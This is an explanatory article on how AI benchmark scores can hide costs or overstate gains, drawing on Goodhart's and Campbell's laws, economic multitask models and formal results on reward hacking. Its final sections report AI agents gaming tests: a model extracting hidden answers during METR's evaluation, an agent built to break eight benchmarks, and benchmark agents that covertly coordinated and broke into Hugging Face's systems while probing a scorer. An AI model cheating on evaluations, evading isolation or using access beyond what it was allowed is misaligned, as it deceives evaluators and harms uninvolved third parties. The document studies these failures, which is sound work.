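# Benchmark gains and unmeasured costs: the limits of judging AI systems by task scores

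## What a task score records and where costs can go instead

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The tasks might be sums, legal questions, faults in a computer program or requests that a system ought to refuse. Companies quote benchmark scores when they announce a model, and journalists repeat them as evidence of the field's progress.

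A task score reflects only what its scoring rule counts. A system can get more answers right while taking longer to produce them, behaving worse on requests outside the test, or requiring the people who work alongside it to spend more of their day checking its output. The score does not reflect these problems, and they may go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Critics of benchmarks often conflate them with inflated scores, which call for a different remedy.

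### From a set of tasks to a ranking

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, adopt a much-cited definition by Raji and colleagues, under which a benchmark combines one or more datasets with a metric, and people take the pair to represent a task or an ability. To build a score, someone collects the tasks and records the answer that will count as correct for each. The system under test responds to the tasks, and the metric, or scoring rule, compares each response with the recorded answer and gives it a mark. An aggregate, usually an average, combines the marks into a single number, and a leaderboard ranks systems by that number. A system that answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 87% and ranks below one that answers 880, whatever else differs between the two. The average is also the same whether the 130 errors are scattered or all fall in one subject.

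Engineers use task scores during development to find errors and choose between designs. Buyers use them to pick a product, operators and regulators use them to judge whether a system is ready for release, and researchers use them to learn what a model can do in general. Branford and Kraft interpret the European Union's AI Act to mean that, once its rules for high-risk systems apply, benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity will help determine whether such a system may go on the market.

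Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, an essay from a Stanford laboratory, distinguishes these uses. A team that wants to know whether its latest version beats the previous one needs a compass, which must put the scores in the right order but can get their level somewhat wrong. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, for which the level itself must be meaningful. Koyejo cites interviews in which Hardy and colleagues found that practitioners of every kind used benchmarks to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but people in product and policy work often judged those benchmarks, and even some they had built in-house for a specific task, inadequate for substantive decisions.

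Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A developer who misreads a score during development may pursue a nonexistent gain and waste a training cycle, while a wrong decision to release affects users who had no part in the measurement. A company can partly protect itself by running a pilot first, but a regulator has less room to do so and relies more on evidence from before release. An unrecorded cost therefore does the most damage when a score designed to guide research is used to justify a release.

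### Proxies and construct validity

Sound reasoning and useful help have no unit of measurement, so a benchmark for them has to use a proxy, a quantity that people measure and try to raise in place of the thing they care about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives everyday examples, such as clicks for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. It also describes a study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The data recorded billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and a patient gets a billing code only by seeing a doctor and having the right tests. The model was therefore largely picking out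 people who use a lot of health care.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers claim it measures. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that the question arises whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that nobody can observe directly. For AI, Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into stages, which Branford and Kraft illustrate with mathematical ability. By "mathematical ability", a software engineer may mean accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may mean something comparable with human thought. The builder of a benchmark first has to choose one definition for one purpose, then design the test to fit it, and then collect scores. A mistake at any stage produces a precise score that is only weakly related to the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure.

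Many benchmark builders skip the early stages. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were measuring, or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This is a stronger claim than the review makes, since a test may be decent even without a published defence.

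Weak construct validity casts doubt on whether a gain is real, but even a real gain can come with a cost elsewhere. A test could measure mathematical ability perfectly and still provide no information about how the same model treats a distressed user, because nobody designed it to.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relation to national income, but by 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse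 once pressure is placed upon it ..." A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart later told the story in an encyclopedia entry, which a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relations anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. He intended the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. He explains that people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities, who want to report success, may also change theirs or overlook the manipulation.

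The original Goodhart's law concerns a relation between two quantities, which may be real before anyone tries to use it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales predict births about a year later. A government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales, but couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The old figures were correct, but the relation they showed depended on customs that the policy disturbed.

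Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examinations. The more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Goodhart accepts this as a restatement of his idea, but it extends the law from forecasts in economics to any grade or ranking and drops his qualifier "tend to".

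Both wordings mention harm only to the measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell also described harm to what is being measured, in a formulation that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says arguably came before Goodhart's. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote, "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". He added that the indicator also becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor.

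Campbell found an example of both in police work. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that officers solve. Officers could raise the rate by leaving citizens' complaints unrecorded until someone had solved them, which made it a misleading indicator. They could also raise it through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. This harms the administration of justice as well as the statistics, and such harm, the second half of Campbell's law, is closest to a hidden cost of a better benchmark score.

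Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and he named indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, such as the census and the American cost-of-living index. Other writers have since built formal models of when pressure on a measure does harm. The laws are a reason to look for costs when developers try to raise a score, but they are not evidence that any particular cost exists.

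### Three explanations for the same complaint

A hypothetical shop scores its support chatbot by how many tickets, or customer requests, it closes. The old version closes 60 of every 100 tickets, and the new version closes 75. Soon afterwards, someone complains that the improvement is a sham.

The new version may close more tickets by promising that a warehouse colleague will call the customer back. Customers would still get their problems solved, but warehouse staff would make 25 calls per 100 tickets instead of 10. This is a cost shift, a change that raises the score and, through the same mechanism, a cost that the score does not record.

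The warehouse staff may instead have been making 25 calls per 100 tickets all along. Nobody counted them until the launch drew attention to the chatbot, and people then blamed the new version. The calls are a real burden and may deserve action, but going back to the old version would not reduce them.

Alternatively, the calls stay at 10 throughout, but the score overstates the improvement. Nine of the 15 extra closures are thank-you notes that the software logs as new requests. The old version left them open, which harmed nobody. The new version therefore solves six more problems per 100 tickets, not 15. This is an overstated gain, meaning a real improvement that is smaller than the score suggests and adds no new cost elsewhere.

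| Per 100 tickets, old version → new version | Tickets closed | Problems solved | Calls by warehouse staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shift | 60 → 75 | 60 → 75 | 10 → 25 |
| Cost that was there all along | 60 → 75 | 60 → 75 | 25 → 25 |
| Overstated gain | 60 → 75 | 60 → 66 | 10 → 10 |

The score is the same in every row, so it can't be used to choose between the explanations. The shop needs a better scoring rule if the gain is overstated, but if a cost has shifted, it needs to decide whether 15 more solved problems are worth 15 more phone calls.

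Real cases often combine an overstated gain with a cost shift. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff on the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried interviews and poor placements. When such an office counted people placed in jobs instead, staff concentrated on the easiest applicants and neglected those who most needed help. Thomas and Uminsky summarise Bevan and Hood's account of English hospitals, where a target for emergency department waiting times produced both problems. Official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours, against 69% in a survey of patients, though patients' recall of waiting times is imprecise. Some hospitals had also cancelled scheduled operations to bring more staff into the emergency room, which shortened the queue there but delayed other patients' surgery.

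### Testing a claimed cost shift

A benchmark gain has shifted a cost if the score rose, the cost rose relative to a suitable comparison, and the same change caused both.

The rise in score is usually easy to establish because somebody has published it, but comparing the calls takes more care. If the shop compares this December's calls with last June's, the difference may only reflect Christmas shopping. If it counts total calls, a chatbot that attracts more customers will look worse even when the number of calls per ticket has not changed. A better design randomly assigns each incoming ticket to the old or new version during the same weeks and counts the calls that follow from each. Campbell wrote most of his paper about this difficulty in judging social programmes, where so many other changes affect the same indicators that one often cannot tell whether a project had any effect. He favoured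 experiments because they reduce the ambiguity, "though often only slightly so".

The condition that most often goes unproved is that the gain and the cost have the same cause. A company that releases a new model has often changed its training data, safety training and standing instructions all at once. If the new model scores higher and also flatters its users more, one change may have raised the score and another may have increased the flattery. A study can settle this by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but comparing two finished products usually can't.

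A claim can also fail the test because records are missing. If nobody measured the cost before the change, the evidence fits a cost shift and a cost that was already there equally well, so the question remains open. Passing the test doesn't show that the change was a mistake, since many worthwhile improvements have costs. The objection is to a decision that leaves those costs out.

### Where a cost can go

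The warehouse is only one destination. A cost that a task score leaves out can land in any of these places:

- Another quality of the same answer may suffer, as when a reply becomes more accurate but also longer, slower, dearer to compute or harder to follow.
- The model may behave differently on requests that the benchmark does not contain; a chatbot trained to close tickets could become readier to agree with whatever a customer claims.
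- Other workers can inherit the labour, like the staff who ring customers back or the engineers who review what a coding system has written.
- Users may pay at a later time, if help with today's task leaves them less able to do the next one alone.
- A particular group can lose while the average rises, for instance customers who write in a less common language.
- Third parties, who neither run the system nor use it, can bear a cost as well, such as a supplier whose inbox fills with automated complaints.

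## Why optimising a partial measure neglects the rest

Two mechanisms can make a score rise faster than the quality it is meant to measure. In reallocation, a system or its developers shift some of their limited effort towards the qualities that earn marks, which can make unmeasured qualities worse. In selection, developers choose the top scorer among many candidates, which usually ranks first partly because of measurement error. Selection normally overstates the gain, though some kinds of error make it harmful too.

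### Effort follows the reward

Economists first developed the theory of reallocation to describe employees. They treated it as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as a worker, whose efforts it can't fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the standard models, which gave the agent one task, to cover several tasks or one task with several dimensions.

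In their model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal burden for it. The efforts benefit the principal and also produce signals, such as a count of items made, which mix the effect of effort with random error. Some tasks may yield a precise signal and others none. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal, and the agent chooses the efforts that best balance expected pay against the burden. The principal sets the rates with this response in mind and also allows for the agent's dislike of risk, since higher rates make pay depend more on random error.

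The main results also require the agent's cost to depend only on the total attention given to all tasks. A higher rate of pay for one task then draws attention away from the others. Factory workers on piece rates may make more items of lower quality. Even if inspectors protect the quality, the workers may neglect or abuse the machines they share. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression.

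The model gives these opponents some support. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to pay. The case for rewarding a task weakens as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, or restrict activities that compete for a worker's attention.

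An AI system is not paid, so the theory applies to it by analogy. A company that wants to lead a ranking may assign its engineers and computing time to the abilities it covers. Training also adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, and each response is limited in length and computation. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models benchmarking itself as a multitask game, in which the loss depends partly on how easily performance on each test item improves.

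### Attributes that a goal leaves out

A worker may care about the job as well as the pay, which limits the neglect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a machine with no such concern. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but can name only some of them in the machine's goal. A constraint, such as finite time or material, stops the attributes from all rising indefinitely. The machine changes the world step by step until it has met its goal as fully as the constraint allows.

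Their first theorem is that, if this process settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly, freeing some of the scarce resource, and use that resource to raise a named attribute. The goal's value would rise, so the process could not have finished.

The theorem concerns complete optimisation and does not establish how much the loss matters. If the lowest value of the unnamed attribute is tolerable, the final state may be acceptable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall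 far enough to do serious damage.

They also give conditions that guarantee the first of these requirements. Each attribute must contribute separately to the person's total value and use up the resource separately, always consuming at least some minimum amount per unit of increase. The extra value from another unit of resource must also shrink towards zero as an attribute grows. Trades between attributes can then be worthwhile at first but later lose more value than they add.

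Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal they give it includes only revenue and engagement. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, an even division would give each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.

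Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to require the machine to leave every unnamed attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the goal is a real gain, though they acknowledge that this is difficult when the unnamed attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to let a person revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Revision alone can't guarantee a benefit, because a wasteful machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first review. It works, at least for small steps, if the machine wastes nothing and the person always names the attributes that currently offer the most value per unit of resource. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state.

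### Two qualities on one budget

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, preprint, March 2026) adapts the multitask model to AI training. "Reward hacking" usually means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. Wang and Huang also use the term for the less obvious neglect of whatever the rule leaves out.

They describe an output by a list, or vector, of N qualities, of which the evaluation measures only K. Each quality improves with the effort spent on it, but every further unit of effort adds less than the one before. The total effort can't exceed a fixed budget. Each quality has a true value w to the designer, and each measured quality also has a weight r in the evaluation. The system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

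- for a measured quality, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)w

The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, each unmeasured quality gets no more effort than it would under the best use of the same budget, and usually gets less. As a result, the total value is lower than the best attainable.

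Suppose an answer has two equally valuable qualities, accuracy and clarity. Each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 100. The best split is 50 each, which brings both qualities to 7.07, for a total of 14.14. Now suppose an evaluation measures only accuracy, with λ = 0.5 and w = r = 1. The effective weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. The system gains most when the last unit of effort yields the same weighted improvement on either quality. With square roots, this means spending four times as much effort on accuracy as on clarity.

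| Budget | Effort on accuracy / clarity | Accuracy (measured) | Clarity (unmeasured) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 100 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 250 | 200 / 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 250 | 125 / 125 | 11.18 | 11.18 | 22.36 |

On a budget of 100, the result is a cost shift, because a benchmark for accuracy would record a 26% improvement while clarity fell by 37% and the total by 5%. If the next version has a budget of 250 and the same weights, accuracy doubles from its original level and clarity returns to its original 7.07. A user comparing this version with the original would find nothing worse, although clarity could have reached 11.18 if the budget had been divided evenly.

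General progress can therefore offset or mask a distortion. A budget of about 111 is enough to bring the total back to 14.14, but clarity is then only 4.71. The total would show no loss, but users who depended on clarity would still be worse off. Wang and Huang's theorem compares a system with the best use of the same budget, so it does not predict that a new model will be worse than its predecessor on unmeasured qualities.

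Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which divides the effective weight of each quality by its true value. For unmeasured qualities the index is 1 − λ, the lowest it can be for any quality. A developer could estimate the true values by asking experts or users, and could often calculate the evaluation's weights from the reward model, a program that scores outputs during training. For example, if raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will weight user satisfaction too heavily. A developer could then use the index to detect the risk of flattery before release.

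The index is more useful for ranking qualities than for judging one in isolation, because the effort a quality gets depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities on the same budget. Wang and Huang treat a measured quality with an index above 1 as getting too much effort and one below 1 as getting too little, but the worked example contradicts this. If the evaluation's weight on accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9, the index for accuracy is 0.95, yet accuracy still gets 78 units of effort instead of the ideal 50.

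### When the best score is partly luck

Selection requires no budget and no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose a laboratory trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the goal, meaning the quality the laboratory wants, and an error, which might come from the particular questions in the test or from an answer format that happens to suit one version.

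Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), each with an average of zero and the same variance. A version scoring 3 might have a goal of 3 and no error, or a goal of zero and an error of 3. An even split is more likely than either, because two moderately unusual values are more probable than one very unusual value, so the expected goal is 1.5. The score is twice the expected gain, but a version scoring 4 would still have a higher expected goal, of 2. Choosing higher scores therefore continues to improve the goal on average, and no other quality has to suffer for it.

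*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to a goal and an error that are correlated. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (a measure of how they move together), the expected goal at high scores is approximately the score multiplied by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, this fraction is 0.8 if the goal and error are independent. A covariance of +1 lowers it to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1, so the score is accurate on average.

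Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. The correlation between score and goal fades among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. They require the goal to vary more than the error. Without that requirement, higher scores can go with lower values of the goal, even under normal distributions. For example, with a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. This could happen if whatever inflated the score also damaged the quality the laboratory wanted.

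### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution, whereas under a heavy-tailed one they are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the consequences when the goal varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang first considered an exponentially distributed error, which has a thicker tail than a normally distributed one. As developers insist on higher scores, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off. Beyond that point, a higher score gives no further information about the goal, but pursuing it does no harm. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.

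If the error follows a power law, whose tail is thicker still, the expected goal rises and then falls, which they call the strong form. Because the goal never exceeds 1, only an enormous error can lift a score far above 1. The error is independent of the goal, so a mediocre system is about as likely to have such an error as an excellent one. Selecting only extreme scores therefore means selecting by error alone, and the expected goal falls back towards 0.5, the average without any selection. Further optimisation loses the earlier improvement, but the developers do no worse than if they had chosen at random.

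How selective a developer can safely be depends on the distribution of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with the heavier-tailed errors they consider and a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. With normal distributions and the same correlation, their approximation gives a limit of about two in a hundred billion. If the goal has a much thicker tail than the error, the systems with the highest scores are mostly exceptional, and strong selection works very well.

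Optimising a measure can do unlimited harm only if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst systems also have the most erratic scores. The highest scores then come increasingly from the worst systems, and the expected goal falls indefinitely. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case of dependence, in which the goal falls towards its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So when the error depends on the goal, the thickness of its tail does not by itself determine whether optimisation harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for this fall to the minimum and classify the independent power-law case as "weak", so the two papers use the same word for different outcomes.

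It is unclear how often benchmarks meet these conditions. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so a very large gap between score and goal would have to come from a very bad outcome on the goal, such as a system passing its tests and then deleting a customer's records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this possibility, in which the upper tail of the error mirrors the lower tail of the goal, but call their discussion "somewhat speculative".

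El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated recommendation systems whose users come to like whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose a system gave users' own tastes a weight of 50 against this influence, when the true weight was 5. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the correlation between the test and real satisfaction was 0.8. But the system with the best test result scored only 986 on real satisfaction, while the highest score was 56,539. The simulation shows that a test can correlate well with real satisfaction overall and still fail among the top-scoring candidates, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

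In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more pessimistically that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They reason that human preferences have many aspects that no formal objective covers, so the error has many ways to grow. They grant that the underlying results hold only for particular distributions and that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance. That uncertainty gives some reason for caution, but it does not make the worst case likely. Many sources of error do not necessarily produce a heavy tail either, since the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution.

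### An early test in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, so researchers can watch a true reward and a proxy reward diverge. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true goal, and blended the two into a series of proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it. They then trained on each proxy with increasing strength and tracked how the true reward changed.

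Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then dropped as optimisation grew stronger in 19.3% of the experiments. This proportion depends on the environments and proxies that the researchers sampled, so it does not estimate how often commercial training goes wrong. The experiments also did not involve language models.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. Every possible way of behaving corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and training moves the system in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly the same direction, both rise while the system is inside the solid. Eventually the system reaches a wall and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each new wall brings the same risk.

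The researchers also designed a rule for stopping training before a drop could begin. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It prevented the drop in every experiment, but it often stopped training too soon because it has to prevent a drop for every true reward within that limit. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment.

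### Fixed budgets and overlapping qualities

The wall in this explanation corresponds to the fixed budget in the economic models. A system that has not reached the wall can improve on measured and unmeasured qualities together. For example, better training may make a model that makes careless mistakes both more accurate and clearer. Improving one quality has to take resources from another only when the system already uses its resources efficiently.

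A fixed budget is realistic for a single answer with a word limit or a training run with a set amount of computation. It is less realistic for successive generations of models, since developers usually add computation, data and staff. Wang and Huang reply that the budget is finite at any given moment. Their comparison with the ideal division of the budget therefore still holds, but it does not imply that unmeasured qualities will decline from one generation to the next.

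The models also assume that effort on one quality does nothing for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom make tasks compete through the agent's cost function, and Wang and Huang make each quality depend only on the effort spent on it. In practice, the same work often improves several qualities. A system that learns to check its intermediate steps may become both more accurate and easier to follow.

Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion, but hold that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect. A change to the worked example shows that neglect can disappear even with imperfect overlap. Suppose that half of all effort on accuracy also counts as effort on clarity. If the whole budget of 100 goes to accuracy, accuracy reaches 10 and clarity, with an effective 50 units, reaches 7.07. The total of 17.07 is the highest that any division can achieve, so optimising the partial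 measure also produces the best overall allocation. An even division would raise clarity to 8.66, which users who care only about clarity might prefer, but it would lower the total to 15.73.

If the measured and unmeasured qualities complement each other more strongly, improving the first could also improve the second. An agent can't finish a long task if it loses track of earlier instructions, so a test that marks only the finished task may also reward a reliable memory. A claim of neglect therefore needs evidence that the two qualities compete in the particular case, not just a list of qualities the benchmark omits.

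In all these models of reallocation, the evaluation is fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system might start putting effort into outputs that evaluators find hard to assess, which would weaken the measurement as well as divert effort from other qualities. They call this the Campbell regime, after Campbell's law. They offer a partial analysis but do not claim a proof.

### Does coverage shrink as agents gain tools?

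Wang and Huang make a bolder claim about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. They argue that as the number of tools grows, the share of qualities an evaluation covers falls towards zero and reward hacking worsens without bound.

Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each interacting pair of tools adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool properly to the other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. If evaluators can cover two qualities per tool, their coverage drops from 36% (20 of 55) to 4% (200 of 5,050). To prevent this decline, the evaluation budget would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

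The conclusion depends on their assumption that the share of tool pairs that interact stays constant as tools are added. They defend it by comparison with software projects, where the possible channels of communication between modules multiply in the same way. But engineers often design modules to limit such connections. If each tool interacts with only four others, 100 tools create 300 qualities, and measuring two per tool still covers two-thirds of them, as it would with 1,000 tools.

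Counting qualities is also of little use in judging their importance, and a test of the final result can respond to many of them at once. When an agent books a flight, an error in almost any combination of tools may produce the wrong booking. A single score can depend on every quality, although Wang and Huang count it as one measured quality because it gives the agent only one direction in which to improve. A score that weighted each quality by its true value would give the agent no reason to neglect any. Such a score is hard to build, but not because it is a single number.

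Even if coverage did fall, the harm would not necessarily grow. Wang and Huang assume that less coverage means more distortion, but their main theorem does not establish this. In a version of the worked example with 100 equally valuable qualities and the same effective weights of 1 and 0.5, the total value falls 5.1% short of the ideal when the evaluation measures 50 qualities, 5.7% when it measures 33, and only 1.7% when it measures 4. The shortfall is small with 4 because the returns to extra effort diminish, which limits how much effort those qualities draw away from the other 96.

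The number of interactions is a reason to test combinations of tools as well as each tool separately. To test whether larger tool sets make agents neglect more, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and comparing its performance on qualities outside the evaluation. They leave that experiment to future work.

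## How systems and developers raise a score without better work

Shifting effort towards what a benchmark measures at least improves the measured quality, but a score can also rise without that improvement. The system may exploit the scoring rule, the test's answers may have entered its training data, or its developer may test many versions and publish only the best result. Each of these overstates the gain, which usually harms people who trust the score, such as a buyer who picks the wrong product. Trying to exploit the scoring rule can also cause damage directly, and a system rewarded for cheating may start to misbehave on other tasks.

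### Exploiting the scoring rule

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

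The result depends on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than eight hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. Discarding the four runs leaves three successes in six attempts, which puts the horizon at eight hours but on less evidence. None of these methods can show whether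 the model would have solved those four tasks without cheating.

METR considers none of its three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had a right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also warns that cheating rates depend partly on the wording of the instructions, and that a lower rate in a future model could mean the model had learned to avoid detection.

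A team at Berkeley built an agent to attack the scoring of eight benchmarks for AI agents. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task. It scored about 98% and 73% on the other two. A high score on these benchmarks therefore can't by itself rule out cheating, and someone has to inspect how the system reached its answers. Because the team set out to cheat, its results do not show that any company's published score came from cheating.

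Neither case harmed anyone outside the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents trying to satisfy a scorer broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and return a hidden string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of those 198 may have had no solution.

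OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research whom OpenAI let into its offices. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

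Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack did not improve the evaluation score. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. OpenAI describes the same reasoning about the scorer, but says that searching for solutions online was also a primary driver.

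Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with the consequences. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. They also analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. They found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

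Nairametrics' *OpenAI rogue agent breached customer at second tech firm during hacking spree* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed break-ins to four accounts at four services, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

These accounts give no total for the damage. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for research on cyber defence. He proposed this to help the whole field, not as an estimate of his company's losses, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to it when Jacobs wrote. The incident also disrupted OpenAI's work, as the company quarantined the model chiefly responsible, delayed large training runs and moved staff to security work.

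The incident does not meet the definition of a cost shift because the score did not rise. The harm came from an attempt to raise the score, so comparing scores before and after would not have revealed the harm.

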